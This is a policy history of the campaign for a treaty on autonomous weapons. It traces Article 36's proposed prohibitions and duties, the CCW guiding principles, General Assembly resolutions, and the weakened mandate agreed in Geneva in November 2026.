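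If the same munition is left active for a week, about 1,000 civilian cars will pass. If the three armoured vehicles come at some unknown point among the cars, the chance that the first engine belongs to an armoured vehicle is about three in a thousand. The sensor works as well as before, but the commander's information about the road went out of date on the first day. With the same outdated information, a munition that could fire repeatedly would kill many people.

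Moyes therefore proposed requiring users to limit the area and duration of each attack enough to make a real legal judgement about it, and to make that judgement shortly before the weapon starts searching. He said they should also know what else matches the target profile. Where both civilian and military vehicles match, he suggested forbidding use in mixed traffic, or at least requiring the user to keep civilians out of the area.

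Moyes set no maximum in minutes or square kilometres. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a week over an empty stretch of sea may be safer than ten minutes in a town. His choice is sensible, but it only partly addresses his own warning about partition, because a government can still call a very large area manageable. The negotiators in Dublin had been willing to write arbitrary numbers into a treaty, which are difficult to argue away.

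Some participants in the CCW talks suggested that software could also recognise things it should not attack, such as ambulances. Moyes objected that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A weapon that holds fire only when it recognises a protected object puts the burden on civilians to make themselves recognisable. He allowed for simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

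### From a ban to prohibitions and duties

Few governments will ban all autonomous weapons if the category includes missile defences, but a ban that covers only imaginary machines that set their own goals will change nothing. Moyes therefore proposed combining bans with rules on use. In Article 36's statement to the expert group in March 2019, he took up a distinction that other delegations had drawn between control by design, which concerns how a system works in the abstract, and control in use.

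His November policy note, published by Article 36, turned this into an outline for a treaty covering every weapon that applies force on the basis of sensor data, without a person assessing the data or setting the time and place of the strike. Within that category the treaty would prohibit two groups:

- weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets;
- weapons too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, such as those whose target profiles change after activation without a commander's approval, or those whose machine-learned profiles a commander cannot understand.

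All the rest would be legal, subject to duties to understand the weapon and to limit where and for how long it operates.

The outline kept only part of what the campaign had won in Oslo, because most of the category remains lawful and campaigners have to argue for each prohibition. The duties put some of the pressure back on users, who must be able to show that they understand and control what they launch.

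Moyes also attached a list of questions for governments. He asked, for example, whether a weapon may identify people by biometric data, and whether people may use a weapon without knowing what else it will attack. He invited states that thought existing law was adequate to answer the questions under that law. The 2005 report on British cluster munitions had used the same tactic, asking officials for evidence to support their assurances. In 2023 Minor was still recommending that the British government answer Moyes's questions.

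The case for banning weapons that target people came mainly from Maya Brehm, who wrote Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). One objection is that such weapons might hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Governments can answer by promising better sensors or by clearing everyone out of the area. Brehm thought clearing areas would gradually shift the burden onto anyone found inside to prove that they were not a target. Her deeper objection was to a process in which a person dies for matching a pattern and nobody considers that person or can give reasons for the death. Precedents for protecting people in particular include the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

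Brehm also warned that this ban on antipersonnel weapons would not be enough, because people also die inside vehicles and buildings, and a government might accept a narrow ban to leave all other weapons unregulated.

When Austria hosted an online conference in September 2021, *International law and safeguarding human control* (Moyes, 2021) presented the prohibitions and duties as the emerging shape of an agreement. Moyes acknowledged that existing law did not require a ban on targeting people, but he argued for one on moral grounds and as a precaution. He compared it with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people rights against purely automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. It is odd that people have no similar protection when software selects them for attack.

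### The guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the CCW's parties instead adopted eleven guiding principles. Moyes assessed each of them in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He welcomed a few, including the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines, but he considered others empty. The first affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, which no state had disputed. None of the principles mentions human rights law, which governs force outside armed conflict.

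He was most critical of a principle, promoted mainly by the United States, that new technology might help in "upholding compliance" with the law. He pointed out that commanders can already comply, because they can always decide not to attack. The governments making this argument did not admit to any current failure to comply that the technology would correct. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, and Moyes thought this ended the text on "a flat note of insecurity".

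Moyes was mainly concerned that governments would treat the principles as an achievement. The text describes them as guidance for further work, but France and Germany had already presented them elsewhere as a political declaration.

### How well the earlier campaigns fit

Some of the most useful criticism of Stop Killer Robots came from people who wanted the campaign to succeed. In 2019, Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* traced its central message to earlier disarmament campaigns. Those campaigns had stigmatised landmines for being unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and had then extended the stigma to cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots said much the same about autonomous weapons, but software might one day be able to make that distinction, which a landmine never will. The message also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as they spare civilians,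 and it encourages governments to offer restricted zones instead of a ban.

Rosert and Sauer proposed putting human dignity first, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is. They conceded that dignity is vague but replied that proportionality, which lawyers use constantly, is vague too. They answered the objection that the victim is dead either way by saying that a society loses something important when it no longer has to think about killing. The argument should hold even as sensors improve. It will not persuade a government that believes accurate machines would save lives, and it applies less to weapons that target empty vehicles or radars.

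Article 36 had already moved in this direction. Its proposed ban on targeting people does not depend on how well machines perform. In his commentary on the guiding principles, Moyes criticised fellow campaigners for saying that autonomous weapons could not apply the rules of war. He wrote that those rules bind people, so complaining that a machine cannot follow them wrongly suggests that it might one day be responsible for doing so.

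Another difficulty is that autonomy is a function, not an object. A cluster bomb can be recognised by its appearance, but the same drone might have a pilot in the morning and select its own targets in the afternoon. Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) argues that states need not settle what autonomy is, because the rules would deal with how systems work and what their users must understand. This is a convincing approach to drafting, but it does not give the public a recognisable object to condemn or inspectors a stockpile to count.

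Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen noted that the campaign also lacked identifiable victims, a simple message and a sponsoring government. Rappert and colleagues had foreseen the lack of victims in 2012 and suggested that campaigners might have to ask for technical information instead of casualty data. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, so a treaty is possible without a long list of victims. But most people find it easier to imagine being blinded than to picture a target profile.

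The war in Ukraine has since made the subject much less hypothetical. By 2025 both sides were reportedly using attack drones that could keep following a target chosen by the pilot, even after jamming cut the radio link. Because a person has seen and selected the target, these drones fall largely outside Moyes's category. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, which would put it well inside that category. The report comes from one side in the war, and outsiders cannot easily check how such a drone behaved in a particular attack.

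If such reports are right, autonomous weapons can no longer be dismissed as science fiction. The reports would also weaken Moyes's claim, made in Vienna in 2021, that states had so far declined to adopt automated killing of people although the technology was available. There may now be victims, but their injuries look the same as those from a piloted drone. An investigator would probably need the drone's software or records to tell the difference, whereas researchers in Lebanon could count unexploded M85s on the ground. Armies that face constant jamming now have a strong reason to keep the technology, which puts it in the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is harder to control.

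## The dispute over where to negotiate, 2021–2026

In December 2021 the CCW's parties met in Geneva for their sixth review conference, and most of them wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, called the need urgent. Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the opponents, and under the consensus rule their opposition was enough to block it. The conference told the expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

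The expert group's next meetings went worse. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, citing sanctions that kept its delegates from travelling after the invasion of Ukraine, and the group spent two of its five days on procedure. In July Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report.

Docherty used both episodes as evidence in *An Agenda for Action*, a Human Rights Watch report she prepared with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in late 2022. The report argues for moving negotiations out of the CCW and compares the talks on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which each took between seven and 15 months. In each case the participants shared an aim from the start, could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, worked to a deadline, and gave small states and campaigners a real role. Nobody had to call a vote on the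 landmine or cluster munitions treaties, but Docherty thought the possibility of one had encouraged governments to compromise.

Governments had to endorse a declaration before they could take full part in the landmine and cluster munitions talks, so their shared aim was partly a condition of entry. This kept out states that wanted to wreck the talks, but it also makes the speed of those talks weak evidence of how quickly a more divided group could agree.

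Some governments told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared looking insincere if they left after spending years asking for a CCW protocol. Docherty replied that the 2019 guiding principles describe the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which implies there are others.

### Four routes to an agreement

Human Rights Watch considered two alternatives, an independent process and a General Assembly mandate. States could also use a little-known procedure in the CCW itself, or settle for a nonbinding declaration.

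| Route | Who can block it | Who takes part | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent process | No single state, if the rules allow voting | States that accept the stated aim, with others observing | A strong treaty with limited membership |
| General Assembly mandate | A majority of the states voting | All UN members | A treaty with the UN's authority, which opponents can decline to join |
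| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority can convene it, but one objector can probably stop a protocol | All states | A CCW protocol, or another deadlock |
| Political declaration | No single state, though sponsors usually soften the text to attract the powerful | Any state that endorses it | Promises that are not legally binding |

An independent process needs a government willing to lead it, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Negotiating in the General Assembly avoids that requirement but gives campaigners less access. During the nuclear negotiations, states held the final drafting sessions in private and excluded even the International Committee of the Red Cross.

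Article 8 lets any CCW party propose a protocol on a new category of weapon. If a majority of the parties agree (65 of 128), the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference and invite every state. But the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore force a negotiation, which it cannot do at an ordinary CCW meeting, but Russia or the United States could probably still block a protocol.

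The model for a declaration on autonomous weapons is the declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which states endorsed in Dublin in November 2022 after talks led by Ireland. It grew out of the concern that Moyes and Rappert had raised about artillery and large bombs in towns, and Article 36 campaigned for it. More than 80 states endorsed it, including Britain, France and the United States. They promised to restrict or refrain from using such weapons, "as appropriate", where civilian harm is likely. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves commanders considerable discretion, but even so, Russia, China and Israel did not endorse the declaration.

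A similar text already exists for military AI. The United States launched a declaration in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It recommends legal reviews, training and oversight by senior officials, but prohibits nothing.

### The General Assembly votes

From 2023, Austria and its partners brought autonomous weapons to the General Assembly each year. A resolution goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

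| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 for | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |

The committee's vote on 1 November 2023 produced the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists China, Iran and Israel among the abstainers.

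The 2024 resolution came closest to creating a second forum. As Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* explains, the resolution brought all UN members into the talks for the first time, including more than 60 that are not parties to the CCW. They met in New York in May 2025, but only for informal consultations with no power to negotiate.

The following resolution returned the focus to Geneva, calling on the CCW to finish its draft so that negotiations could follow, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly had the votes to start its own negotiations, as it had done for nuclear weapons, but chose to put pressure on the CCW instead. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

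Small changes in these totals mean little. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 to 166 to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded votes in favour only at the second stage. The majority was large partly because the resolutions demanded little, and a government could support a report or two days of talks without wanting a treaty.

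### Using both tracks

Meanwhile, in 2023, the CCW's parties had told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair drafted these elements in a rolling text and revised it from session to session. On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporters at more than 70 a year later.

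Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* welcomed the Brazilian statement soon after it appeared. The organisation noted that the draft lacked a ban on systems that target people, which it considered critical for protecting civilians, and that this was unlikely to change soon. It still wanted negotiations to start, though it thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto the move.

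Much of the article criticises Britain. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had told the General Assembly in 2024 that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules". British officials repeatedly called the CCW their preferred forum, and in May 2025 Britain helped to lead a joint statement in New York that described it as the best chance of progress. Yet Britain did not join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in the CCW. Article 36 concluded that the May statement was meant to keep the discussion in Geneva. That is an inference about motive, and Britain could have answered that the expert group's mandate had more than a year left. But supporting the CCW while declining to negotiate there has much the same effect as opposing a treaty.

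Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots, which Moyes coordinated until 2024, sought to build a majority in New York while pressing for a mandate in Geneva. Although Moyes had criticised the standing disarmament forums in 2012, neither group simply urged states to abandon the CCW. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots said that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place.

Other supporters of a treaty did the same. In September 2026, six governments sponsored a forum in New York with the International Committee of the Red Cross and several other organisations. Ministers there called for negotiations to begin at the CCW's November conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

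This patience was reasonable because France and Germany had said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW, and governments like theirs were unlikely to leave it before it had clearly failed. But nearly five years passed between the two review conferences, and in that time the technology reached the battlefield in Ukraine.

### Geneva, November 2026

The expert group finished its work in September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text that defined the weapons and could lead to treaty talks. Campaigners were less pleased. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, considered the September report heavily watered down. His account of what followed is the most detailed.

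In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. They wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, as Løvold explained in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

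The conference opened on Monday 16 November with an argument about who could speak. The day before, Løvold had warned in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that Russia would object to hearing from observer organisations such as the European Union. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute disrupted the opening day. Russia blocked the agenda, as it had in March 2022, and much of the later bargaining took place in closed meetings.

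Schialer's proposal had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates had put all the important parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others wanted the new text mainly to clarify existing law and to add rules only "where necessary".

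On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The states that wanted a treaty then gave way several times. The proposal changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

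Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer provided for a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation had said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

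The loss of the word "protocol" may matter more than the change of verb. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. That mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva text leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. Any state can therefore object first to the instrument's contents and later to making it binding.

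Russia's role is clear from the final hours, but the American role is harder to establish because the meetings were closed and Løvold attributes the last specific objections only to Russia. Løvold says both countries had gradually weakened the text since September, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from both. The United States seems to have helped weaken the mandate, and Russia seems to have ensured that it stayed weak.

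The new mandate runs to 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The half-full view has some merit, since the parties had asked for possible measures in 2021 and for elements of an instrument in 2023, and they now want an instrument. But states missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres had set for launching treaty negotiations.

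Campaigners reached the same conclusion as Human Rights Watch had four years earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged dissatisfied states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". By early December, no government appeared to have followed Norway's 2006 example by announcing a separate process.

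### Counting the supporters

Estimates of how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total midway through the November conference as 98. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian figure of more than 100. Campaigners also use a running total of about 130, which includes statements made over several years and in any forum, some by states outside the CCW.

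That last figure is easy to confuse with the 128 countries, including Russia and the United States, that agreed on the expert group's text in September. Agreeing on a text for discussion did not commit those countries to a treaty, and the 163 votes in the General Assembly don't measure support for one either.

Even the lowest count, 98, is well above the 65 parties needed to request a conference under Article 8, though it may include a few states that are not parties. It would also be a majority in the General Assembly. Nobody has counted how many of these governments would back a treaty negotiated against the wishes of Russia and the United States. Some of them may have supported a CCW protocol because those two countries would have had to accept it.

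### A treaty without the leading military powers

The main objection to moving negotiations out of the CCW is that the resulting treaty would bind only the states that least need restraining. If Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", it is unlikely to join a treaty that other states write without Russian participation. The United States and other leading developers could also stay out, while the treaty's members gave up weapons that could still be used against them.

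This objection is weaker than it was for nuclear weapons, because the possible members include states with important arms industries. France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Pakistan joined the Brazilian statement of 2025. Human Rights Watch points out that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, and argues that a strong treaty can influence states outside it through stigma. A treaty on autonomous weapons would look more like the cluster munitions ban than the nuclear one if the European producers joined, but it would have much less practical effect if they refused to negotiate outside the CCW.

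Shared rules might also influence states that never joined. An American commander working with European forces would need to know which systems those allies could lawfully use or support. States that stayed out at first could join later, with the rules already written. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to treaty members would have to design for human control. This kind of pressure had some effect on the cluster munitions industry, but suppliers can easily get around it with software. Making two versions of a cluster bomb is expensive, but a company could sell the same drone to two customers and enable automatic target selection for only one of them.

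The same flexibility makes compliance hard to verify. An inspector who finds no forbidden software on a drone today learns little about what its owner will install tomorrow. Arms control has managed without inspections before, as in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Many of the rules that Moyes proposed also concern use, and the laws of war have always depended on armies to follow such rules and on investigators to examine suspected breaches. A treaty could help investigators by requiring armed forces to keep records of each attack. But a state with a hostile neighbour will worry about cheating that it cannot detect in time, and Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention suggests that such a state might stay out of a treaty or leave it.

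Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute regard "treaty or nothing" as a false choice, because governments can tighten their own policies and weapons reviews, and agree on common practices, without waiting for a treaty. Article 36's work on the explosive weapons declaration shows that campaigners can accept non-binding rules in some cases. With the new Geneva mandate running to 2028, such measures may be all that states can achieve together for now.

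Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that voluntary principles could make autonomous weapons seem legitimate as long as users followed them. The danger is greatest when opponents of a treaty offer such principles instead. The United States and five other countries had proposed "principles and best practices" that March, and Britain had proposed a manual on how existing law applied.
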